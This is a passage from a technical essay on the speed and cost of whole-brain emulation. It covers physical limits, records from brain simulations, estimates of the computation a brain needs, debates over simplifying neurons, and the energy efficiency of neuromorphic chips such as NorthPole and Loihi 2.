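A data centre can easily supply 10 megawatts, but cooling the machine requires spreading it out. At the heat density of a GPU, 10 megawatts requires about 10 square metres of chips, and the pipes, power supplies and racks around them might fill a hall 30 metres across. A signal would cross this hall in 0.15 microseconds, about 1/6,700 of the time a spike takes to cross a brain. For a million-fold speedup, the signal would have to cross the machine in a nanosecond, in which it travels only 20 centimetres. So a brain that ran a million times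 faster, with all its delays shortened in proportion, would have to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat from a space about 20 centimetres wide. Longer wires also use more energy, so a machine that filled the hall would need more than 10 megawatts to run at the same clock rate.

Speed also competes with memory for power. Cannell suggests that brains evolved to favour memory over speed because an animal that learns has to store its experiences. He estimates that a lifetime of human sensory input, well compressed, would roughly fill the storage capacity of the brain's synapses. Whatever the reason, a copy of the brain needs all that memory, so it cannot trade any of it for speed.

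### A time budget on existing chips

Nobody manufactures Cannell's ideal device, but a 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for AI development estimates what existing chips could do. The news aggregator PulseAugur attributes the memo to djbinder, a user of the online forum LessWrong. Djbinder worked on it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, but claims the ideas and most of the main text. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed estimates, so the arithmetic needs checking.

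Djbinder assumes a fairly detailed model, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments, each with its own ion channels. The computer updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any starts the next. An emulation running at the speed of a living brain has 100 microseconds for each step, and one running N times as fast has 100/N microseconds.

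Memory determines how many chips the emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes) and about 10^19 floating-point (arithmetic) operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Djbinder's central figure is 20,000, which relies on storing many of the numbers at low precision and deleting the weakest synapses. Deleting those synapses might be harmless, but nobody has shown this in a detailed brain model.

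The emulation saves most of its arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. An average neuron fires perhaps once a second, so a program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would spend nearly all its time calculating that nothing had happened. The voltage inside a neuron changes continuously, however, so the chips have to update the neurons at every step. Each neuron takes about 345 operations, and an H100 can do at most 1.3 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second:

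86 × 10^9 neurons ÷ 20,000 chips = 4.3 × 10^6 neurons per chip

4.3 × 10^6 × 345 ≈ 1.5 × 10^9 operations per step

1.5 × 10^9 ÷ (1.3 × 10^14) ≈ 11 microseconds.

At five times real time, a step can last 20 microseconds. The neurons need 11 of those, which leaves 9 for the synapses and for communication between chips. At ten times real time, a step can last only 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone need. Djbinder concludes that an emulation could run up to about five times faster than a person, but probably not ten times.

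The calculation of 11 microseconds is correct, but it assumes that the chips run at their theoretical peak and that about three decimal digits of precision are enough. A voltage close to the firing threshold needs more, as djbinder acknowledges. At the next higher standard precision, an H100 does about half as many operations per second, so the neurons take about 22 microseconds per step. The emulation then could not run at five times real time even if everything else took no time.

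Memory traffic is a worse problem, and here djbinder's conclusion does not fit the memo's own inputs. djbinder allows 64 bytes of reading and writing for each spike that arrives at a synapse. With 170 trillion synapses each receiving one spike a second, the chips have to move about 11 petabytes for every simulated second. Twenty thousand H100s can move about 60 petabytes a second in theory. But the synapses that a spike reaches are scattered around the memory, and djbinder expects the chips to achieve only 10% to 30% of their peak on such irregular work, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. The simulation would then run at 0.6 to 1.7 times real time. Deleting half of the synapses first would double that to between 1.1 and 3.3 times. Five times real time therefore looks like an upper limit for this machine, and a speed close to real time is more likely.

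The emulation would also be expensive. At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An hour of the emulation's thinking would therefore cost $40,000 at real time, or $8,000 at five times real time. Djbinder compares this with $200 an hour for a senior professional, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 14 megawatts, which is more than Cannell's ideal device would use to run a million times faster than a brain.

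Much of this gap comes from djbinder's assumptions that the chips are general-purpose and the neurons are detailed. Point neurons need roughly a hundredth of the computation, which would cut the 11 microseconds to about 0.1. Custom chips that stored each synapse's weight beside the circuit that used it would avoid most of the memory traffic.

Communication would then set the limit. Chips have to exchange spikes at least once in every period as long as the shortest delay between neurons on different chips. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as standard in distributed simulation. If the delay is 0.1 milliseconds and each exchange takes one hop at LineShine's speed, the emulation cannot run more than about 93 times faster than real time. If the programmers can arrange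 the neurons so that the shortest delay between chips is one millisecond, the limit rises to about 930 times. In a large network many messages need several hops, so a real machine would probably fall short of both figures.

A speed-up of about a hundred times seems possible with custom digital chips and current networks, if point neurons are good enough. Accelerated analog chips already run small networks faster than living tissue, but they can hold far fewer synapses.

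### How fast simulations have run

The best evidence for large speed-ups comes from a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, based on the wiring of rats and cats. It has about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues report a record speed of 22.7 times real time, which let them simulate 15 minutes of activity in about 40 seconds. They used four Graphcore IPUs, machine-learning processors in which every core has its own fast memory. Earlier machines ran the same model more slowly. The table gives the speed of each as a multiple of real time.

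| Year | Hardware | Speed (multiple of real time) | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine | 1.0 | 601 nJ |
| 2022 | Two servers with ordinary processors | 1.9 | 480 nJ |
| 2023 | One GPU | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | 35 reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) | 20 | 48 nJ |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 13 nJ |

(The energy figures are only roughly comparable, because some include a whole circuit board and others only the processor.)

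The gains come largely from better hardware. Schöfmann and colleagues note that researchers in the field would like to reach 100 times real time. Neuroscientists want this speed mainly to study learning, which takes hours or days in a living brain.

When the researchers doubled the number of processors from four IPUs to eight, the simulation slowed from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. In each step of the simulation, the cores update their neurons, gather the spikes, exchange them and deliver them to the right synapses. Updating the neurons took the least time, so dividing that task among more processors saved little, and spreading the model over more processors made it harder to keep the work local. Anyone who tries to speed up a brain emulation by adding chips will run into the same problem.

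Four IPUs were also the fewest that could hold the model. At the same density, a brain with 10^14 synapses would need about 1.3 million IPUs. Energy would be less of an obstacle. At 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, emulating a brain with 10^14 events a second would take about 1.3 megawatts in real time, or 30 megawatts at 22.7 times real time. Each event would still use about 65,000 times as much energy as it does in a brain, and these figures cover only the processors.

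Larger models have run much more slowly. Helmholtz's *Faster than the Biological Model* (2022) reports that a conventional supercomputer took 30 seconds to simulate one second of a network with several million neurons, the kind used to model the visual cortex. In November 2012, IBM's SyNAPSE project simulated 530 billion neurons, more than six times as many as a human brain has, and ran 1,500 times slower than real time, according to Popular Science (2013). The computer drew 8 megawatts, so each simulated second used about 3,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $500 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

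The best-documented run at the scale of a human brain used 14,012 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that each simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average. Djbinder cites about 120 seconds for a 2024 simulation of the same size on the same number of GPUs. The 2024 simulation may have been slower because its neurons fired more often, which means more messages. At the faster speed, one simulated day takes more than two months. If the GPUs cost $2 an hour each, as in djbinder's estimate, a simulated hour at that speed would cost about $1.8 million.

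Researchers have continued to build larger and more detailed models. Feng and colleagues describe a simulation of the mouse cortex that ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had only 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it modeled each neuron in detail instead of as a point. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that researchers at Jülich, in Germany, showed that their supercomputer JUPITER can run a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. That is about the size of the human cerebral cortex.

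In 2026, Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. Their program sustained 24.4 × 10^15 operations a second, only about 1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18. Much of the difficulty is that messages average 357 bytes, while the network is efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) had already identified memory and communication, rather than computation, as the bottleneck at this scale, and Zanichelli and colleagues agree. Faster arithmetic would therefore do little to speed up an emulation unless memory and networks also improved.

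These simulations are also easier to run than an emulation would be. Feng and colleagues base their wiring on brain scans that show the connections between regions but not individual synapses. Because the synapses are drawn from a statistical pattern, the program can save memory by regenerating them with a fixed rule whenever it needs them. A particular person's synapses follow no such rule, so an emulation would have to store them and change them as the person learned. The mathematician Thomas Nowotny, quoted by Tangermann, similarly distinguishes a simulation the size of a brain from a simulation of the brain. Helmholtz adds that realistic dendrites and learning may need many more equations than the simple neurons in most of these models. Each addition would slow the simulation further on the same hardware.

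No simulation of a whole human brain is known to have matched the brain's own speed, even with simple neurons and invented wiring. The record 22.7-fold speed-up was for a simulation with about one two-hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human cortex. Nothing engineers have built supports the claim of a two-million-fold speed-up, though these results don't rule out a fast emulation on hardware designed for the job.

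### Ten bits a second

Slow axons may not be the main reason people think slowly. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. In one of their examples, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits a second. Other demanding tasks, from solving a Rubik's cube to playing fast video games, give similar figures.

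The senses, by contrast, take in about 10^9 bits a second. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell uses an average of about 10 bits a second for a single axon, so one of the brain's 86 billion neurons can send out roughly as much information as the whole person does. A lack of wiring capacity therefore can't explain the limit on behaviour. Zheng and Meister consider the cause unknown, but they link it to the fact that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time. They suggest that the brain's central machinery evolved to steer an animal through its surroundings, where the animal can follow only one path at a time.

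The estimate counts only the choices that matter to the task. It leaves out the typist's posture and the exact movements of her fingers, for example, so the brain as a whole processes far more than 10 bits a second. But conscious decisions, which matter most to the case for superhuman intelligence, seem to come at about this rate.

A faithful emulation would keep this bottleneck, because it comes from how the brain is organised. At five times real time, the emulated typist would produce 50 bits a second, still from one train of thought, and her simulated senses would take in five times as much. Faster hardware increases both rates equally, so the ratio of input to output stays at a hundred million to one. To change that ratio, an engineer would have to redesign the part of the brain that causes it, and neuroscientists don't yet know which part that is.

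## Could the brain's units be replaced by simpler ones?

A neuron has to stay alive as well as compute. It reads its genes, builds proteins, repairs its membrane and burns sugar, and by one estimate such upkeep takes about half of the brain's energy. A computer copy of a brain can leave out much of this upkeep because a program has no cell to maintain. It is hard to say how much, because neurons use many of the same parts for upkeep and computation. The proteins a neuron builds include the receptors at its synapses, and some of its metabolic reactions closely resemble the ones that carry signals inside it.

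If a much simpler unit could do a neuron's work, an emulation would need less computing power and could run faster. If not, the emulation would have to include most of the biology and would lose much of its supposed advantage.

### Two estimates, 14,000 times apart

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. The second scales up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, whose function artificial systems can already approximate. The third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, and the fourth, which he treats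 only briefly, uses the communication between neurons. He gives the most weight to the first method, for which he finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at below 10%.

Zanichelli and colleagues instead estimated the computing needed to run a biological model of the brain in real time. In the more detailed of their two cases, each neuron has five compartments, and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. Running this version takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 14,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

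Much of the gap comes from bookkeeping. The detailed model updates each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, at about eight operations per update:

1.7 × 10^14 × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19.

The neurons add only 3 × 10^17, about 2% of the total. Carlsmith's 10^15, spread over the same synapses, is about six operations per synapse per second, or about six per arriving spike if an average neuron fires once a second. Three changes reduce the larger figure to the smaller one.

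| Version of the model | FLOP/s | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse updated 10,000 times a second | 1.4 × 10^19 | – |
| Synapses updated only when a spike arrives | 3.1 × 10^17 | 44-fold |
| Point neurons in place of five compartments | 2.0 × 10^16 | 16-fold |
| Simpler arithmetic for both synapses and neurons | 10^15 | 20-fold |

The first saving doesn't make the model any less realistic. Between spikes, the state of a model synapse decays along a known curve, so the program can leave the synapse alone until the next spike and then calculate its state in about 100 operations. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to reduce computation by several orders of magnitude, even in the detailed case. On these inputs, though, it can reduce computation by at most a factor of 47, because the program must still update the neurons at every step.

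The other two savings come from removing biological detail, and together they total about 320-fold. The dispute over simpler units is whether a brain could lose that much detail and still think. With point neurons alone, the total falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17.

Neither estimate gives the computing power needed for a working copy of a person. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out glial cells, the chemicals that adjust whole networks at once, and all long-term changes in the synapses, so even their more computationally demanding emulation could not form a new memory. They add that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments, which would increase the computation proportionally. The 2008 roadmap's estimates range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

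Carlsmith assumes that somebody has already written the right software, which need not resemble a brain. He also warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates. He counts only arithmetic, not memory. Eight H100 chips can in theory do 10^15 operations a second, but they hold only 640 gigabytes in total, while storing a brain's synapses would take a petabyte or more.

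### One neuron, five to eight layers

Real neurons do more than add up their inputs, which is all that point neurons do. The best-known measurement of how much more is a 2021 experiment by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, reprinted in Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex would fire in response to a given pattern of input. A network needed five to eight layers of units to do this well.

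Then they removed one kind of receptor from the model neuron, and a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The receptor, called NMDA, responds to the transmitter glutamate. Unlike the other common glutamate receptors, it passes much current only if the voltage across the nearby membrane is already raised. When several synapses on the same stretch of dendrite fire together, their joint effect is therefore larger than the sum of their separate effects. This lets a branch respond to a particular pattern of inputs in space and time. Beniaguev and his colleagues found weights that resembled a set of such patterns in the trained networks.

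This is bad news for the lowest estimates. Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, divided among 86 billion neurons, leaves each of them about 12 operations per millisecond. A network that reads 7,000 synapses every millisecond needs at least 7,000 operations for its first layer alone. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, that comes to about 10^17 a second, the very top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, and the remaining layers would add to it. (A program that skipped the silent synapses could do better.)

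But the number of layers measures how hard a neuron is to imitate with one kind of artificial network, and another kind of program may need much less computation. The networks also imitated a computer model of a neuron, so the result leaves out anything the model lacks. Finally, the networks had to reproduce the neuron's whole range of responses, and a brain may not use all of it.

The experiment can also be read more hopefully. Most of the difficulty came from one receptor and the shape of the dendrites, so a designer who wants a simpler neuron knows where to concentrate the computation. The trained network still predicted well on inputs far outside its training range, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace neurons with something else.

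### Circuits built from simple units

Even if a single neuron is complicated, its complications might have little effect on how a circuit behaves. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* (Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of one layer of the mouse's visual cortex with 45,000 neurons. The 10,000 in the middle had 100 to 200 compartments each, and the neurons around them were simple point neurons. The team adjusted the strengths of the connections using only two half-second stimuli, a moving pattern of stripes and a grey screen. Without adjusting the model further, they showed it other stripes, photographs, film clips, flashes and moving bars, and compared its responses with recordings from live mice. The model reproduced many of the recorded responses, but not all.

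Next they replaced all the detailed neurons with point neurons. The simplified circuit showed the same trends and did acceptably on many measurements, but its numbers matched the mice less closely. It was better at some things, such as producing the fast rhythms seen in the cortex, when its synapses acted over a realistic stretch of time instead of all at once. The model's agreement with the mice depended heavily on a wiring rule that neurons which prefer similar stimuli connect more often and more strongly.

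So an engineer could apparently drop the compartments, keep the wiring and lose only some accuracy. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the detailed version was rather simple. Arkhipov and colleagues gave their neurons electrically active channels only at the cell body, and gave each synapse a fixed time course. Their dendrites could hardly have produced the NMDA effect that made Beniaguev's neuron so hard to imitate, so the experiment does not show what a circuit loses without it. They chose this design partly to reduce the computation needed, and partly because the available models with active dendrites weren't much better at predicting when a cell would fire. That finding fits badly with the view that dendrites do the important computing.

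Researchers have mapped the whole fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models combining this map with simple units have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming, without measurements of every cell's inner workings. This is probably the best evidence for simple units, because the wiring came from a real animal and the predictions were about things it does. But feeding and grooming are largely inborn and don't require the fly to learn anything new.

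The evidence is thinner at human scale. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model that uses 68 billion point neurons to simulate the human cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that fine-tunes movement. It reproduced a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and its main output cells fired at rates within the range seen in animals. They also give results for the simulation of 86 billion neurons that ran on 14,012 GPUs. Its designers tuned it to brain scans of people rating pictures. The simulated scan then correlated at 0.75 with the real one across the cortex, and the model predicted the ratings moderately well. But brain scans average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so very different sets of neurons could have produced the same match.

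Parrots and songbirds have roughly twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight, and crows, whose brains are the size of a walnut, solve some problems about as well as apes. In one comparison that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, neurons in the macaque cortex received between two and five times fewer synapses than those of mice. Mammalian neurons are therefore larger than they need to be, and mouse neurons have more connections than a more intelligent animal needs. But birds' neurons are still living cells that use the same chemistry, so they show that brain tissue can be more compact, not that a few lines of arithmetic could replace it.

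### Pruning and distillation

Someone with a working emulation could try to shrink it directly. The simplest method is pruning, which deletes the synapses that seem to matter least. The memory needed to store the synapses determines how many chips an emulation needs, so pruning saves money almost in proportion to the number of synapses deleted.

Many of a neuron's synapses might be prunable. Beniaguev cites work suggesting that about 90% of the excitatory synapses on a cortical neuron have a negligible effect on the voltage at the cell body. If a neuron has some 10,000 of these inputs, keeping only the 1,000 or so with a substantial effect would cut the memory needed for them to a tenth. But weak inputs can add up. If each of the other 9,000 had a tenth of the strength of a strong one, together they would contribute almost as much as the 1,000 strong ones.

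Beniaguev also suggests that the weak synapses may be a reserve that can grow stronger when the animal has something new to learn. On his account, a neuron chooses its inputs in two stages. It has perhaps 100,000 axons within reach, forms synapses with 10,000 of them, and strengthens the best 1,000. An emulation without the other 9,000 might behave exactly as before at first, but lack the synapses it needs to learn new things. The programmers could let it grow new synapses, but the program would have to keep track of which axons pass near which dendrites, which would take up memory again.

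Distillation, a more ambitious method, trains a smaller model to produce the same outputs as a larger one. Beniaguev's experiment did this for a single neuron, training an artificial network to match the outputs of a biological model. An engineer could do the same for a patch of cortex or a whole brain region by recording all its inputs and outputs. Another option is to ignore the brain's internal activity and train the smaller model on what the emulated person says and does.

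The second approach has very little to work with. If human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, and the brain has 10^14 synapses that store about 5 bits each, then the behaviour would need

5 × 10^14 ÷ 10 = 5 × 10^13 seconds,

or 1.6 million years, to carry as much information as the synapses hold. The spikes of all 86 billion neurons, at 10 bits a second each, could carry it in about ten minutes. In practice it would take far longer, because neurons repeat much of what other neurons have already signalled. A student doesn't have to recover every synapse either, and a good deal of what one person does is what anyone would do. The gap is so large, though, that a distillation which preserves a particular mind almost certainly has to use signals from inside the emulation.

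### Seconds and years

Most of these experiments lasted seconds. Arkhipov and colleagues left out long-term learning because their simulations covered several seconds at most. In ZAPBench, which Zanichelli and colleagues single out as one of the field's most advanced tests, a model is given 10 seconds of activity from the brain of a larval zebrafish and must predict the next 30. The recordings cover more than 70,000 neurons but take only one sample a second, which is far too slow to detect individual spikes.

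Such tests can mislead. A patient with severe amnesia may be unable to form new lasting memories but still talk sensibly for half a minute. An emulation with the same defect would pass a 30-second test, but it would be useless for the purpose discussed here, because a mind that cannot learn would make little progress in science or in any job that takes more than a few hours.

Simplification is also most likely to damage learning. A unit that fires at the right moments reproduces a neuron's output, but a synapse changes according to what happens around it. In the theory that Beniaguev favours, the signal for change is the local calcium concentration, which depends on where the synapse sits on the dendrite, which channels are nearby and which neighbouring synapses have just been active. Synapses far out on a dendrite can strengthen even when no spike travels back to them from the cell body,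 and an inhibitory synapse in the right place can prevent its neighbour from changing. A point neuron has no dendrite, so it lacks the spatial information these rules use. Beniaguev doubts that it makes sense to study learning in synapses without the dendrites.

Small errors can also build up. Suppose that a simplified learning rule makes synapses 0.1% too strong each day. No 30-second test would detect it. After ten years, if nothing corrected the error, the synapses would be

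1.001^3650 ≈ 38

times too strong. Real brains do have mechanisms that hold their activity within bounds, and an emulation might inherit them, but those mechanisms are slow and chemical too, and a simplified model may well lack them.

The only direct way to find out is to run both the teacher and the student for a long time and see whether they diverge. At the $40,000 an hour calculated earlier for a detailed emulation, running the teacher for a year at real-time speed would cost about $350 million. More machines could run more copies at once, but they wouldn't reduce the time needed to simulate a year for any one copy.

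An engineer who cares only about intelligence can avoid some of these problems. The student has to learn well, but it doesn't have to learn the same things as the original person, and artificial networks already learn by rules that no brain is known to use. A simplified brain that used one of those rules might do excellent work. But it would no longer be a copy of anyone, and the original person's success at learning wouldn't guarantee that it would learn well too.

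### The case for living cells

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience at Edinburgh, thinks there is a general reason to expect simplification to fail. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she asks whether people could feasibly reproduce what a brain does in another material, rather than the usual question of whether this is possible in principle. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if it has a formal description that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells. The description must also account for everything the system is known to be able to do, which for a brain means everything cognitive.

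Today's artificial networks meet the first condition and fail the second, because they leave out nearly all of the brain's chemistry. A model of every molecule might meet the second, but nobody could afford to run it. She argues that no description in between will meet both:

1. Signalling costs energy, and neurons are expensive to build and maintain. Large brains help animals to survive, so evolution favoured those that got the most signalling from the least material and energy.
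2. A physical object carries more information if the code makes use of the object's own peculiarities. Someone who signals with an arm that is either up or down sends one bit. If she uses the angle of the arm, she can send many more bits with the same arm, up to the point where the viewer can no longer tell the angles apart.
3. A code of this kind is hard to transfer, because another object has different peculiarities.
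4. If a sparse description captured everything the brain can do, the details it left out would be idle. The brain would then be wasting much of its capacity to signal, and evolution could not afford such waste.
5. So the brain's abilities depend on the fine details of living cells, and a description without those details will lose some of the abilities.

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible, and that the only feasible path to it runs through synthetic biology.

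The fourth step is the weakest. Ignoring a detail takes resources, but so does using one, because the cell has to protect every signal from noise and from the other reactions around it. Chirimuuta mentions this limit but doesn't estimate how much detail it rules out. The spike seems to be a case where the brain uses energy to keep a signal simple. A spike is all or nothing, so it discards the exact voltage that set it off, and it uses a lot of energy to deliver a clean signal at the far end of an axon.

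Beniaguev suggests why evolution might favour such simplicity, in a preface he calls loosely grounded. Chip designers keep a circuit's logic separate from the way it is manufactured. A chip that exploited every quirk of this year's manufacturing process would be more efficient, but its designers would have to start again when the process changed. Evolution also has to improve parts one at a time. Animals whose parts worked together through standard connections may have evolved faster than animals in which everything depended on everything else, even if the standard connections wasted some energy. If so, some of the brain's details do nothing useful, and an engineer could leave them out.

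Still, Chirimuuta does not claim that the brain is optimal, and she allows that its dependence on its material may be weak or strong. She cites the surprisingly good performance of Arkhipov's simplified circuit as a sign that the question is open. Her argument does not include an estimate of how much computing the chemistry would need, and she calls for such estimates. The H100's peak speed and power draw, given earlier, allow a rough one.

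| FLOP/s needed | Where the figure comes from | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central estimate | 8 | 5.6 kW |
| 1.4 × 10^19 | Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed model | 108,000 | 75 MW |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith's unlikely high case | 7.7 million | 5.4 GW |
| 10^30 | Top of the 2008 roadmap's range | 8 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^18 W |

These figures ignore memory and assume that every chip works at its peak, so real machines would need more power. At 10^21 operations a second, the emulation would use about a thousandth of the world's power production, which is absurdly expensive for one mind but physically possible. At 10^30, it would use a million times as much power as the world produces. Today's chips could reach about 10^24 if they used all the power the world produces. So Chirimuuta is right about feasibility if a computer has to follow the brain's chemistry almost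 molecule by molecule, but wrong by several orders of magnitude if a few compartments and a decent learning rule are enough. She infers that adding biological detail would be prohibitively expensive from the strain that large artificial networks already put on the richest companies, but those companies are still far from any physical limit.

Her premise about evolution also matters less to an engineer, who isn't limited to 20 watts. It explains well why a brain with so little power would use chemistry for everything it could, but a machine with 20 megawatts can use brute-force arithmetic to do what a cell does with a well-shaped protein, as long as the arithmetic stays within the limits in the table.

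Chirimuuta's second condition is demanding. A digital copy that never felt the effect of caffeine, or that learned at an unusual rate, would fail to reproduce a known ability or trait of the brain, even though it might still prove theorems. She uses "human-like intelligence" to mean the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, reached by approximating the brain's own processes. She says her conclusion does not rule out artificial networks with an "alien" form of intelligence, now or later. Her conclusion is therefore compatible with the case for a superhuman machine, which would have to outperform people but not resemble them in every respect.

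Chirimuuta's argument is a bigger problem for a cheap and faithful copy. A person's way of learning, moods and judgment over years depend on the slow chemistry that simplified models leave out first and that researchers have tested least. If she is right that only living cells can supply this chemistry at a tolerable cost, the engineer would have to build with neurons. Because their axons are slow, the machine could be larger than a human brain but hardly any faster.

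## What have brain-inspired chips and algorithms gained so far?

An engineer who wants some of the brain's efficiency can build one of its features in silicon instead of copying or growing a whole brain. Chirimuuta points out that neuromorphic designs have so far copied the brain's electrical signals but not its chemistry, and that most of them use ordinary chip technology. She doubts that such machines can match everything a brain does, but grants that some of the brain's ways of saving resources may work in other materials.

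The brain's energy use, calculated earlier as 0.2 picojoules (0.2 × 10^-12 joules) per synaptic event, is a rough yardstick for these machines. The nearest equivalent on a chip is a single use of one stored weight. A synapse may do more than that, so small differences in energy use between a chip and a brain mean little.

### Memory beside computation

Most computers have separate memory and processors, so they have to move each of a model's weights to the processor before using it. An H100 chip can move about 3 terabytes a second, enough to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory about 40 times a second. A typical language model uses nearly every weight once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. If the model fills the chip's memory, a single user can't get more than about 40 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

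IBM's NorthPole chip has 256 cores, each with its own memory beside its arithmetic circuits. The cores hold only 192 megabytes in total but can read it at 13 terabytes a second:

13 × 10^12 ÷ (192 × 10^6) ≈ 68,000 times a second.

NorthPole runs ordinary artificial networks rather than spiking ones, and borrows mainly the position of its memory from the brain. IBM first tested it on ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising images. According to NAND Research (2023), NorthPole was 25 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's V100 and five times as efficient as the newer H100. The tests measured efficiency in images processed per joule, according to TechRadar.

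Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), who all work for IBM, tried a harder task in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*. They ran a code-writing language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards and on several GPUs.

| Chip | Requests handled together | Time per token | Tokens written per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 |
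| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 |
| L4, a low-power GPU | 1 | 9.3 ms | 1.5 |
| L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 19 |
| NorthPole | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42 |

IBM's headline figure, that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU, comes from comparing NorthPole serving 28 requests with an H100 serving one. NorthPole is about nine times as efficient as an H100 serving 16 requests, and 2.2 times as efficient as a fully loaded L4, though the L4 takes 47 times as long per token. The team couldn't measure how a GPU's power changed with its load, so they used the same power figure at every load, which probably makes the lightly loaded GPUs look worse than they are. NorthPole also benefited from using 4-bit signals where the GPUs used 16 bits. On the other hand, IBM made it with an older 12-nanometre process, and newer manufacturing should improve it.

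The lower precision reduced accuracy only slightly. In a Python test, the model solved 29.2% of the problems on NorthPole and 30.0% on a GPU when given ten attempts at each.

In this experiment the model read one prompt token for each token it wrote, so it used each of its 3 billion weights about 84 times per joule. Counting only the energy used by the cards, each use of a weight took 4 picojoules, or 20 times what the brain uses for a synaptic event.

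The advantage shrinks as the model grows. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion weights on 84 cards in six servers. The model matched the original's average score on 19 benchmarks (56.8 against 56.4) and wrote a token every 2.8 milliseconds for each of 28 users. The servers and cards together drew 10 kilowatts and produced about one token per joule. By the same arithmetic, each use of a weight took about 65 picojoules, more than 300 times the brain's figure.

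Some of that power went to the servers, which draw 3.7 kilowatts even when idle. The cards also form a chain, and each user's next token passes through them almost one at a time, so 28 users can keep only about a third of the cards busy. The cards have no room for more users because their small memories also have to store each user's conversation. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards. One H100 can hold that model's weights, which take up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

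### Sending signals only when something happens

Most neurons in the cortex are silent at any given moment, and a silent neuron uses little energy for signalling. Event-driven chips work similarly. A core sends messages only for nonzero values, so the receiving core does no arithmetic for the zeros.

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores of this kind. *All On-Board* (2026) describes a test in which the chip both simulated a cart with a pole standing on it and learned to keep the pole upright. To reach the same success in training, the chip used less than a thousandth of the energy that a laptop processor did. Nearly all of the saving came from lower power, since each weight update was only 2.8 times faster. A V100 GPU running standard software also used about a thousand times as much energy as Loihi 2, but the researchers warn that its version of the task differed too much for a direct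 comparison. The network is also so small that it leaves most of a large processor idle, so much of the ratio probably comes from the overhead of running a big chip at all.

*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compared the chip with a GPU on a harder image-processing task that involved describing each image with as few active features as possible. The task suits Loihi 2 well because most of the units become inactive. Loihi 2 used much less energy than the GPU in every configuration compared, but the GPU was faster, often by a large margin. The energy figures exclude each chip's idle power.

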